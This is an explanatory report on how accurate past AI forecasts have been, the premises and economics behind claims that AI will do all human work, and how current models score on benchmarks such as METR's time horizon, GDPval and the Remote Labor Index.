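| AI researchers, December 2024 | Median date of about 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem in maths | 2054 | Looks much too late: AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |
| Sam Altman, January 2025 | The first AI agents may "join the workforce" in 2025 | End of 2025 | Missed |
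| Dario Amodei, January 2025 | Models that "gradually get better than us at almost everything" over two or three years | January 2028 | Not yet due |
| Amodei, March 2025 | AI writing 90% of code within three to six months | September 2025 | Missed |
| Amodei's company, Anthropic, March 2025 | "Powerful AI", on the level of Nobel laureates in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027 | Early 2027 | Not yet due |
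| Amodei, May 2025 | AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years | May 2030 | Not yet due |
| Gary Marcus, on a forecast of July 2025 | The idea that AI would soon make great progress in maths was "pure fantasy" | None given | Wrong |
| Expert panel, autumn 2025 | 10% chance of AI solving, or substantially helping to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2027 | End of 2027 | Looks too low: AI seems to have solved one in September 2026 |

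Simon, one of the founders of AI research, is the usual example of hype. RealClearHistory's *Computers Don't Give a Damn* (2020) dates his prediction that machines would be able to do any job to 1965. Muehlhauser (2016), who checked the original texts, dates it to 1960 and found that in the next sentence Simon expected people to keep their greatest advantage in work with rough surroundings, unusual problems or face-to-face contact. The capability forecast failed, but the economic one has held up quite well. The forecast by Good, a British mathematician, is easier to score because he defined the event and gave a rough probability for it, above 50%. The event didn't happen, so his Brier score is worse than 0.25.

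Hinton, whose research on neural networks underlies modern AI, also said that people should stop training radiologists. But the number of radiologists in the United States rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), a website that marks well-known predictions, counts this as a miss. That is a fair verdict on Hinton's advice, but his forecast was that software would do better than radiologists, and he never said at which part of the job. A hospital can buy software that reads scans better than its staff and still need more staff, so the headcount tests a claim about employment rather than his claim about capability.

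The same website marks the three claims from Musk, Altman and Amodei that fell due in 2025 as missed, although two of them are hard to judge. Altman said only that agents *may* join the workforce, and nobody agreed beforehand what that would involve. Amodei's 90% could refer to the code at his own company or to all the code in the world, and the two figures might be very different. Musk's claim attracted an offer of a bet, and Marcus reports in *$10 million says we won't see human-superior AGI* that the investor Damion Hankejh was willing to raise the stake to $10 million. Musk has since moved the date. A table in *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* lists his forecast for AGI as the end of 2026, less than four weeks away.

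Early in 2025, Axios' *AI's promised nirvana is always a few years off* explained that such dates are convenient because they are close enough to be exciting and far enough away for people to forget them. That describes Musk's record well, but it doesn't fit predictions about mathematics, where the sceptics were much less accurate than the optimists.

The Millennium Prize problems are seven famous questions in mathematics, each with a $1 million prize. AI Impacts' survey of researchers in 2024 put the median date for AI to solve a problem of this kind at about 2054. According to Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026. Only a year earlier, experts in LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey, had put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040 (*Wave 2*, 2025). If the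 solution survives formal checking, which could take several years, their 10% scores 0.81, and Todd's own forecast of 7% by the end of 2027 scores 0.86. Events with a 10% chance do happen, so a single bad score doesn't prove that the forecasters reasoned badly. But forecasters had underestimated AI in mathematics before. On the Mathematical Olympiad, superforecasters score 0.95 and experts, who put the chance at 8.6%, score 0.84.

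Some people who expected slow progress made specific predictions. Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu bet that AI would reach at most one milestone on a list by the end of 2025. The list included an Olympiad gold medal and a robot that could wash and put away dishes. By early 2025, traders on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines* gave them an 8% chance of winning.

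### Too early or too late

By September 2026, the website AI Forecast Ledger had settled five predictions and counted one as correct. That one concerned the Olympiad gold medal, on which the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had bet against the researcher Paul Christiano. Todd concluded that almost everyone had expected too little of the previous eighteen months. These findings can both be right because they cover different people and different questions. The website covers the most prominent claims, which tend to come from famous people and to concern jobs or superiority to humans. Todd mostly used numerical forecasts of test scores and revenue. Company leaders were the main group he found too optimistic, and only slightly, since what they expected in six months usually took between six and eighteen.

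That rule of thumb is based on a short period of very fast progress, and it comes from Todd, who had argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility. It fails completely for Simon's prediction, which allowed twenty years and is still unmet after more than sixty. But Todd is open about his own wrong forecasts, which also underestimated the speed of progress. He had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths problems, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

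Numerical forecasts about AI have been more accurate on some subjects than others. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the predictions of 421 people with what happened that year. Their median forecasts were mostly close for five technical tests but too low for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which reached $30.4 billion against a forecast of $16 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, when only about 0.6% did. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* reports similarly mixed results for a well-known scenario of very rapid progress. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly ahead of the scenario's $18 billion, but its valuation reached $500 billion four months later than the scenario predicted.

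Forecasters in the 2022 tournament underestimated AI but were too optimistic about clean energy, so general caution about new technology doesn't explain their error on AI. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50.

The thirteen predictions in the table prove little, since another author could pick thirteen that made either side look foolish. Muehlhauser examined a collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the first AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and the guests in one series of interviews. Some famous forecasts may never have been made. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky as promising a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years", but Minsky denied saying it. Collections of quotations also leave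 out people who said nothing memorable. In a 1972 survey of 67 computer scientists, 42% thought human-level machines were more than fifty years away, which suggests that experts of the period were much more cautious than Simon.

No one has a proper track record of predicting when AI will do all human work, because such a forecast can't be resolved until it happens or the deadline passes. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses. Accuracy on nearer-term questions is a weak substitute for that record. In Epoch AI's data, people who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 predicted 2025 test scores about as well as people who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy over the first few years was almost unrelated to how dangerous they thought the rest of the century would be.

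## The argument that AI will do all human work, premise by premise

People who expect AI to do all human work have no track record to point to, so they need an argument. Developers seldom spell one out. A strong version has five premises:

1. Everything people can do at work results from physical processes, in the brain and the rest of the body.
2. Machines can achieve whatever those processes achieve.
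3. Research will continue until such machines exist.
4. The machines will then cost less than people who do the same work.
5. Employers and other buyers will use machines wherever they cost less.

If all five are true, AI and robots will do all human work.

Premises 1 and 2 show only that such machines are possible. A city on the Moon also seems possible, but it may never be built. Premise 3 takes the argument from "possible" to "AI will be able to do all human work", which is the full-automation claim as developers usually make it. The argument needs premises 4 and 5 to reach "AI will do all human work", because someone also has to want the machines at their price. None of the five premises includes a date, so "soon" needs separate evidence about speed.

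### Whether such machines are possible

Few scientists dispute premise 1. A stroke can take away a person's speech, and an anaesthetic can stop a patient from doing anything. Anyone who rejects the premise has to explain how a non-physical mind contributes to people's work, a problem Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia put to Descartes in 1643. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) raises it again for anyone who thinks a machine's intelligence could transcend physics, since events without mass, charge, location or velocity would have to affect things that have them. Philosophers who believe that conscious experience is more than physical can still accept premise 1, because it concerns only what people can do.

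AI research began with a version of premise 2. John McCarthy and three colleagues coined the field's name in a funding proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth. They conjectured that every feature of intelligence can be "so precisely described that a machine can be made to simulate it". In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects that they avoided having to support this claim by calling it a conjecture.

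Later writers have looked for support in physics. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer, a quantum one if necessary, can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. If he is right and a brain is such a system, then a computer can in principle do whatever a brain does.

Jobst Landgrebe, who founded an AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith accept premise 1, since they are strict materialists, but reject premise 2. They have argued since 2022 that AGI is mathematically impossible. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) give three answers to the argument from physics. First, Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture. Second, even if it is true, it helps only someone who already has the right equations and the starting state of a brain's roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and nobody can obtain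 these. Third, a perfect simulation of one brain would reproduce only one course of events, so it would not help predict an open environment.

Landgrebe and Smith's main argument concerns learning from past data. A process is "ergodic" if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at many cases at once. They borrow an example of a non-ergodic process from the physicist Ole Peters, a gamble that multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal chances. Averaged over all players, money grows by 5% a round, because the average of 1.5 and 0.6 is 1.05. But a typical player wins about as often as they lose, and one win and one loss leave them with 90% of what they had (1.5 × 0.6), a loss of about 5% a round. A few very lucky players account for all the growth, so the average is a bad guide to what will happen to any one player.

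Landgrebe and Smith think that people and their surroundings are non-ergodic in a much deeper way than this gamble. A language model learns from a sample of past data, and machine learning theory guarantees good results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution as the sample. Conversations, markets and organisations keep changing, so new cases come from a different distribution, and Landgrebe and Smith conclude that no sample will ever be good enough.

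That is a sound reason to distrust test scores. It is less convincing as a proof about machines in general, because people face the same changing world with brains that have also learned only from the past. Landgrebe and Smith reply that a brain can respond suitably to a new situation without any preparation, and that this ability is what intelligence is. But they also accept that brains are physical, and evolution produced brains without a mathematical model, so it is unclear why engineers would need one to build an intelligent machine.

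The philosopher Jonathan Simon (2023), reviewing the book in which they first made the case, distinguishes copying a particular brain from building something of the same kind. Models can produce storms that behave as hurricanes do, even if none can predict to the minute when a particular hurricane will reach land. Likewise, an AI that did legal work would not have to reproduce any actual lawyer. Simon also doubts that people cope with complex systems as well as the argument assumes. Nobody handles a hurricane by intuition, and the best tools people have are imperfect computer models.

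William Rapaport, in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2024), points out that Landgrebe and Smith often write that no "known" or "existing" mathematics can model a brain, which leaves open that future mathematics could. Rapaport, a computer scientist at the same university as Smith, also asks why a machine would have to be perfect. A self-driving car is good enough if it has fewer serious accidents than human drivers. In the University at Buffalo's *New book co-written by UB philosopher claims AI will “never” rule the world* (2022), Smith came close to conceding the first point when he said that overcoming the barriers would take a revolution in mathematics greater than the invention of calculus. In the 2026 essay, he and Landgrebe give their opinion, which they do not prove as a theorem, that the human mind cannot create such mathematics.

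Landgrebe and Smith also predict that AI will fail on material unlike anything in its training data. AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem, and it could not have been trained on the solution because none existed. They could answer that proofs follow strict rules and that their argument was always about systems that don't. That would be fair, but it would narrow their claim to work such as nursing and management. Premise 2 remains unproved, but their objection gives no strong reason to think it false.

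### Whether research will get there

Premise 3 is partly a prediction about politics, because research could stop before it reaches its goal for reasons that have nothing to do with intelligence. Investors could lose patience, or governments could ban it. The survey Sandle reported found that many AI researchers want a slowdown.

The older technical objection is that people can't explain many of their skills. A cyclist can't say how they keep their balance, and an experienced nurse may know that a patient is getting worse before they can say why. The philosopher Michael Polanyi wrote about such knowledge in the 1960s, when programmers had to write every rule into a program by hand. Machine learning avoids this problem because a system can learn a skill from examples, even if nobody has explained the skill.

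The argument also depends on having examples of the work to train on. People had filled the internet with text for their own reasons long before anyone trained a language model on it, but no plumber has recorded what their fingers feel as a rusted joint begins to loosen. Landgrebe and Smith argue that such practical skill is unconscious and that suitable training data for it could never exist.

"Never" seems too strong, because engineers can put sensors in gloves and cameras on helmets, and a robot's failed attempts to loosen a joint also give it examples to learn from. But a robot produces these examples slowly. It has to practise in real time and sometimes breaks the pipe, whereas a chess program can play an enormous number of games against itself overnight. Simulated practice is faster but only as good as the simulation, and wet cloth and old plumbing are hard to simulate well.

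Robots may still improve quickly. Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, predicts that by 2027 AI will be able to control robots that do simple physical jobs, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed. He said this in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a discussion with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026). Wiring an old house is much harder than folding laundry.

Office work has a different data problem, because its results can be hard to check. Software can test a program or check a mathematical proof, so an AI can make millions of attempts and learn from each result. But it may take years to see whether a company chose the right strategy, and even then luck may explain the outcome. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, see a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.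 They had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research and gave the resulting papers to expert reviewers, who rejected them unambiguously.

If they are right, success in mathematics is little evidence of when AI will be able to run a hospital department. But AI could improve at both kinds of work even as the gap between them widens, and Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. The rejected papers are also first results, which the three researchers plan to update with newer models. Their finding is strong evidence against AI doing all human work soon, but only weak evidence against it ever doing so.

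### What people can earn when computing is scarce

Economists have a standard reason to doubt premise 4, that machines able to do everything will also do it more cheaply, even though it seems to follow from the first three. The reason is the principle of comparative advantage, which the English economist David Ricardo made famous in 1817. Even if one party is better at everything, both gain when each does the work in which its advantage is greatest or its disadvantage smallest.

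Suppose there are only two kinds of work, designing machine parts and writing letters to customers, and AI is better at both.

| | Designs per hour | Letters per hour |
|---|---|---|
| One AI server | 100 | 20 |
| One person | 1 | 2 |

There are 10 servers and 100 people, and customers need 200 letters an hour. If the servers write the letters, all 10 are busy, and the people produce 100 designs an hour. If the people write the letters, all 100 are busy, and the servers produce 1,000 designs an hour. The second arrangement is far better, although a server writes letters ten times as fast as a person. In the time a server takes to write one letter, it could produce five designs, while a person could produce only half a design in the time they take to write one.

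The example works because servers are scarce. With unlimited free computing, nobody would have to choose between designs and letters, and nobody would pay a person for either. In *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, Benzell and Fradkin mention that AGI's relation to people is often compared to people's relation to ants. Some argue that even beings that far above us would find it worthwhile to trade with us, because they would always have something better to do with their time.

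Comparative advantage guarantees people something useful to do, but not a good wage. Suppose a server costs $200 an hour to rent and writes 20 letters in that time. Each letter then costs $10, and no customer will pay a person more. Someone who writes two letters an hour can therefore earn at most $20. If the rent fell to $10, they could earn at most $1. Better software would also lower the most they could earn, since a server that wrote letters twice as fast would halve the cost of each one.

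The economist Pascual Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, proves a general version of this result. Restrepo, who has advised Anthropic on economics since May 2025, defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of work with a finite amount of computing. He then lets the supply of computing grow without limit. In the long run a worker's hourly wage w obeys

w ≤ p × c

where p is the price of a unit of computing and c is the amount needed to replace an hour of the worker's labour. For people who can do several tasks, c refers to the one that takes the most computing. In the example this is letters, because an hour of a person's letter-writing saves a tenth of a server-hour and an hour of design saves only a hundredth.

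As servers multiply, they start writing letters too. If people still wrote all the letters, an economy with 1,000 servers would produce 100,000 designs an hour but only 200 letters. Restrepo points out that this is consistent with Ricardo's principle, which doesn't require the larger partner to specialise. Once servers also write letters, people earn the maximum, and their share of all income depends on how much computing they replace. A hundred people replace 10 server-hours an hour. Alongside 10 servers, they would receive at most half of all income (10 out of 20), but alongside 1,000 servers they would receive about 1% (10 out of 1,010). Their wages need not fall as this happens. In Restrepo's model, more computing always adds to output, so the price of computing settles above zero and wages stay positive, even as the workers' share of income shrinks towards zero.

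He also finds that workers as a group would earn at least as much as before AGI, because they could always withdraw to a zone without AI and produce what they used to. He admits that this no longer holds if the zone has to compete with AI companies for another scarce resource, such as land. In *Discussion*, a reply to his paper, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) add that he compares full automation with no automation. Today's economy is partly automated, and workers could lose if it became fully automated.

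It is unclear how long computing will stay scarce. Restrepo cites estimates of 10²¹ operations a second for all the world's computers, based on figures from 2023, and 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ for one human brain. By those estimates, the world's computers matched between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The supply has grown since, and an AI may need far fewer operations than a brain for the same job, but even 100,000 brains' worth of computing is very little for a world of more than eight billion people.

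Thompson and colleagues doubt that the supply of computing power can keep growing at its past rate. For ordinary processors, the yearly improvement in performance per dollar fell from 48% around 2000 to 8% by the early 2010s. Chips for AI have kept improving for longer but face the same physical limits. Better algorithms have made up for much of this slowdown. Between 2014 and 2023, they improved language models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in computing would have, or roughly a threefold increase every year, while more efficient hardware contributed a factor of only 45.

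They also cite a 2024 analysis of visual tasks, such as inspecting goods, that AI could already do. It estimated that many would remain cheaper for people to do for decades, even if the cost of automating them halved every year. Each system in the analysis did only one kind of task. A general model can spread its cost over far more customers, so today's AI may become cheaper than people much sooner than the analysis estimated. The analysis still shows that people can keep doing a task long after machines are able to do it.

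Premise 4 also assumes that wages stay fixed. If wages fall, a person who now costs more than a machine may come to cost the same and keep the job. In Restrepo's model, people can keep working indefinitely while nearly all income goes to the owners of computing power, so AI can account for almost the whole economy while people still do some of the work.

### Whether buyers would use AI for everything

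Some tasks hold up all the others. The economists Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones studied the effect of such bottlenecks in their 2019 chapter on AI and economic growth. They used a continuous range of tasks, but a version with n separate tasks is easier to follow:

Y = [(X₁^ρ + X₂^ρ + … + Xₙ^ρ) / n]^(1/ρ)

Y is total output, and each X is the amount of one task that people or machines get done. The number ρ describes how well tasks can stand in for one another. When it is below zero, no amount of one task can make up for a lack of another. If ρ is −1, the formula becomes

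Y = n / (1/X₁ + 1/X₂ + … + 1/Xₙ)

Suppose an economy has ten tasks, people do one unit of each, and output is 1. If machines then do unlimited amounts of nine tasks while the tenth stays as it was, output rises to 10 and stops there. If everyone who did the other nine tasks retrains for the tenth, so that people do ten units of it, output can reach 100. It can grow further only if people get better at the tenth task or machines learn to do it. An economy with 90% of its tasks automated could be very rich and still depend completely on human labour.

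People who do the tenth task would also be extremely well paid, since doing more of the other tasks would add almost nothing to output. Their high pay would give every AI developer a strong reason to automate that task next. In Restrepo's model, all bottleneck work is eventually automated. He counts growing food, producing energy and advancing science among the likely bottlenecks.

Restrepo calls other work supplementary, because the economy can keep growing even if the amount of that work stays fixed. His examples include crafts, hospitality, customer support, judging court cases and possibly academic economics. In his model, machines could do this work, but it may never be worthwhile to use them, because the computing power has better uses and plenty of people will do the work for less. He gets this result without assuming that customers prefer a human. So in his model, AI may not do all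 human work even if premises 1 to 3 are true and markets are perfectly efficient.

Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in work from 2018 and 2019, add that technology creates jobs as well as removing them. They order tasks from oldest to newest, with the newest at position N. Machines do every task up to position I and people do the rest, so the range of human work is N − I. Automation raises I, and new tasks raise N. People don't run out of work as long as N rises at least as fast as I. In the past, people kept finding work partly because machines built for old tasks usually couldn't do the new ones, just as a power loom couldn't repair looms.

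Whether this will continue depends on how quickly AI can learn a new job. If AI could learn one as fast as people do, it could compete for new tasks from the first day, and *I* would keep up with *N*. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) grants that current models are a long way from this. He says that they lack basic abilities to learn, that this limits their usefulness, and that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems but can't be his video editor.

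Buyers may also be slow to use machines that would save them money. Kapoor and colleagues expect the pace of social change to depend more on how quickly people and organisations adapt than on progress in AI. They point to clinical trials, which take years however quickly AI can suggest a new drug, and to resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers. Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. Electric motors took decades to transform factories because owners gained little from them until they rebuilt workshops laid out around a central steam engine.

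The usual reply is that competition will push firms to adopt AI quickly. A law firm that refuses to use AI may lose its clients to a new one that charges a tenth as much. This argument holds where new firms can enter freely, but a hospital can't open without a licence, and a court has no competitors. Restrepo's model includes none of these delays because he assumes the economy is always organised as efficiently as possible, which amounts to assuming premise 5.

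### How soon

The two best-argued recent forecasts come from Patel and Erdil. Early in 2026, Patel would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match or surpass the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thought it could do so as early as 2027.

Patel starts from mathematics, where AI went from a high-school level to solving a Millennium Prize problem in about two years. Critics say AI solves problems other people have posed and doesn't open up new fields. Patel accepts this but thinks the limitation matters much less in AI research, where a laboratory mainly wants to know whether a new method makes models better and can measure the answer. He therefore expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly months. The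 automated researchers would then make as much progress in one year as there was between GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and GPT-6. By the end of that year, AI would also be good at the open-ended work it can't do now.

Patel has evidence for the early steps. METR, an independent organisation that tests AI models, spent three months inside Anthropic and concluded that the company was progressing on well-defined tasks twice as fast as a year earlier, probably mostly because it used AI. Anthropic reported that Claude led more than 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, compared with under 1% in February. These figures come from one company and show that AI speeds up research in which people still choose many of the goals. The rejected papers that Kapoor and colleagues describe are evidence against the next step.

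Cindy Wu, a reader of Patel's essay, objected that the hard part of AI research is deciding what to measure and getting the data to improve it. Patel replied that researchers already have good measures, such as how well a model predicts text it has not seen or how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also helped pay for a study of how models improved between 2019 and 2026. It found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering text and generating artificial examples, which AI researchers can do without being experts in anything else. That answers Wu fairly well for text, but not for manual work such as plumbing.

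Erdil thinks full automation is equally likely to come before or after 2040. He disagrees with forecasters like Patel mainly about what happens when AI researchers multiply but computing power and real-world data don't. He doubts that better software alone could set off a chain of improvements that produces, say, ten years' progress in six months. He gives this a 10% to 20% chance in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who also took part in the discussion, puts the chance above 50%.

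The bottleneck formula shows why they can disagree so much. Suppose progress in AI needs both ideas and experiments, and AI multiplies the supply of ideas by 1,000 while the computing for experiments stays the same. If ρ is −1, progress less than doubles in speed. As ρ approaches zero, so that ideas can partly replace experiments, progress becomes about 32 times as fast (the square root of 1,000). Nobody has measured ρ for AI research well enough to settle the disagreement, and past data may not help much, because no laboratory has ever had a thousand times more researchers than it could supply with computers.

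Patel and Erdil disagree by less than the ten years between their dates, because they are forecasting different things. Patel's date is for AI that matches the best experts, while Erdil's is for the automation of all work, which would presumably take longer because it also requires robots and buyers are slow to adopt new technology. Both forecasts could therefore come true. Erdil also thinks Patel's scenario has a real chance, and his own expectations have moved closer to Patel's. In 2025 he and Tamay Besiroglu appeared on a podcast episode titled *AGI is Still 30 Years Away*, where they compared AI with the Industrial Revolution and stressed that steam power was only one of many changes that had to happen together, in farming, transport, law and finance.

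### Where people disagree

Sarma and colleagues sort disputes about AGI into three kinds: whether current methods can get there, how fast capabilities will then grow, and how quickly the economy will adopt them. The first two concern premise 3, and the third concerns premise 5. Very few professional AI forecasters dispute premise 1, and premise 2 has good support, though no proof. If governments allow the research to continue, premise 3 is probably true given enough time. That could take four years or forty, depending on progress in open-ended work and physical skill, and on how much AI can speed up its own development. The evidence on all three is thin.

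Premises 4 and 5 hold for a great deal of work, but probably not all of it. Comparative advantage, supplementary work and licensing laws would each leave people something to do even if machines could do everything. So someone could agree with Patel that AI will surpass every expert by 2030 and still expect people to run hotels in 2060, at wages that depend on the price of computing.

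## How much human work AI can do now

In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led Epoch AI's index, which combines the results of many AI tests. The same month, Epoch AI gave these two models and four others the kind of work its own staff do. None of the six met Epoch AI's standard for its employees (Hong, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, 2026).

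AI has generally done worse the more a test resembles a real job. An investor who had seen only one of these results, such as the one a company chose to quote, would therefore have a poor idea of how close AI is to doing all human work.

### Exams and open problems

Exam-like tests, including FrontierMath, consist of short questions with known answers, and they are becoming too easy for AI. Sarma and colleagues write that leading tests often "saturate" within two years, meaning the best models score too close to the maximum to tell apart. Test questions also leak into training data.

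High test scores would be weak evidence that AI can do people's jobs, even if no test questions had leaked. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, point out that test designers want questions that separate new models from older ones, and these may do little to separate AI from people. Designers also prefer questions that are easy to mark. Developers sometimes train their models for the test, much as schools coach pupils for a college entrance exam.

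The mathematical results of 2026 are much better evidence, because the problems were unsolved and their answers could not have leaked. In October, OpenAI released an AI-written proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solutions to many optimisation problems. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof introduces a completely new construction. In November, OpenAI released a proof that the fastest way to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps. Many researchers had expected n², as Maier (2026) notes in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4*. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had sought since 1859, also came in November, again with AI. According to Mowshowitz (2026) in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*,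 Fable 5.2 has also solved two open problems in theoretical physics.

This is expert work by any definition of AGI, and some of it no expert had managed before. But mathematics is a field where software can check the answers.

### Tasks measured in human hours

METR's time horizon puts AI's progress on a human scale. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, gives the same tasks to an AI, and works out how long a task takes a person when the AI succeeds half the time. For each model it fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. One way to write such a curve is

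p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a person needs, p is the AI's chance of success, h is the time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is 12 hours and β is 1, the AI succeeds at 92% of one-hour tasks, 80% of three-hour tasks and 33% of 24-hour tasks. People often take the horizon for the time an AI can work unattended. In fact the hours describe how hard the task is for a person, and an AI that succeeds is usually several times faster.

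In March, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 as about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March thought that prediction was much too cautious.

The interval is so wide because METR had too few hard tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes a set of 228 tasks, 31 of which take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of those 31. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a rough correction for errors in task lengths that lowers the best models' horizons by about 30%, though the true figure could be anywhere between zero and 60%. Since May, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

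On 20 November, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities are still growing exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but models are weaker where a task calls for judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its researchers considered none of them useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

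AI does much better at research where the goal is to improve a number. In a pilot for METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers gave people eight hours to make a piece of AI training software run faster, and randomly assigned each person either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others did in eight, so they were about 1.8 times as fast. That is a large gain from a few months of model development, but the pilot tested only one task and measured success by how fast the software ran.

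Evidence from inside the laboratories is harder to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that AI has roughly doubled Anthropic's pace on well-defined research. It also states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. Anthropic said it redacted the details because they could help competitors.

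OpenAI and Google have released more about how their own staff use AI, and Naam (2026) uses these figures in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* to challenge the time horizon. Naam estimates METR-style horizons from general test scores and compares them with success on real work in the two companies. At 80% reliability, the estimates are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal horizon for the same models, and 41 times as long as Google's. METR removes impossible tasks, but employees don't check for them before asking an AI, which may explain part of the gap. Impossible tasks are unlikely to account for a factor of 33, though, and METR has also found that AI does worse on messy tasks than on tidy ones.

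### Tasks from 44 occupations

METR's original tasks come almost entirely from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. GDPval, OpenAI's 2025 test, covers a wider range of work. Experienced professionals in 44 occupations wrote its 1,320 tasks based on their own work, such as preparing a legal brief or a nursing care plan. Other professionals from the same occupation compare the AI's version with a human one, without knowing which is which.

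GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released in December 2025, reached parity with the professionals on GDPval, and Claude Opus 4.6 probably did better, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*. GDPval doesn't measure whole jobs, which largely explains why these models had not replaced a large part of the office workforce by the spring of 2026 despite their scores. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that the tasks are well defined and largely self-contained. A legal task, for example, comes with the documents and a description of the brief to write, but a lawyer in an office may spend more time finding out what the client wants, or persuading the client not to sue, than writing the brief.

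GDPval's occupations come from the largest sectors of the American economy. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, think this is a mistake, because the best models will be worth their price in only a few fields. Their test, GDPx, has 206 tasks from 11 such fields, including chip design, law and quantitative trading, and deliberately leaves out government and property. GPT-6.2 Astra came first in November, although it did badly at software engineering. GDPx is useful for judging where AI will make money, but judging whether AI can do all human work also requires testing it in less lucrative fields.

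Mertens and colleagues studied a wider range of work than either test, using over 6,000 tasks from the US government's catalogue of occupations and more than 60,000 ratings by experienced workers. They found that AI improves steadily across most of these tasks and rarely jumps from useless to excellent in one narrow area. But they chose only text-based tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so their sample excludes the work AI is worst at.

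### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index comes closer to a real job because it uses work that clients had already paid freelancers to do. The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI collected 240 finished projects from freelancers in 23 fields. The projects took more than 6,000 hours in total and were worth over $140,000, according to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* page. Scale AI reports that the median project took about 11.5 hours and cost $200. An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files, and human judges decide whether a client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

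The best agent completed 2.5% of the projects when the test appeared in October 2025. By July 2026, Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, ahead of Opus 4.8 at 8.3% and GPT-5.5 at 6.3%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Some early reports put Fable 5 at 16.1%. 新智元's *AI打工大排行* (2026), a Chinese account of the results, explains that American export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. Two newer versions of Fable have come out since, so 15.8% probably understates what AI can do in December.

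In one of the judged projects, a client wants an engagement ring redrawn with a different stone. Fable 5's ring is far better than earlier attempts, but the prongs that hold the stone look careless. In another, a client needs a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 produced a handsome picture with an image generator, but its actual 3D model of the room was a crude, untextured mass. The Center for AI Safety says a client would reject all three of the Fable 5 projects it shows.

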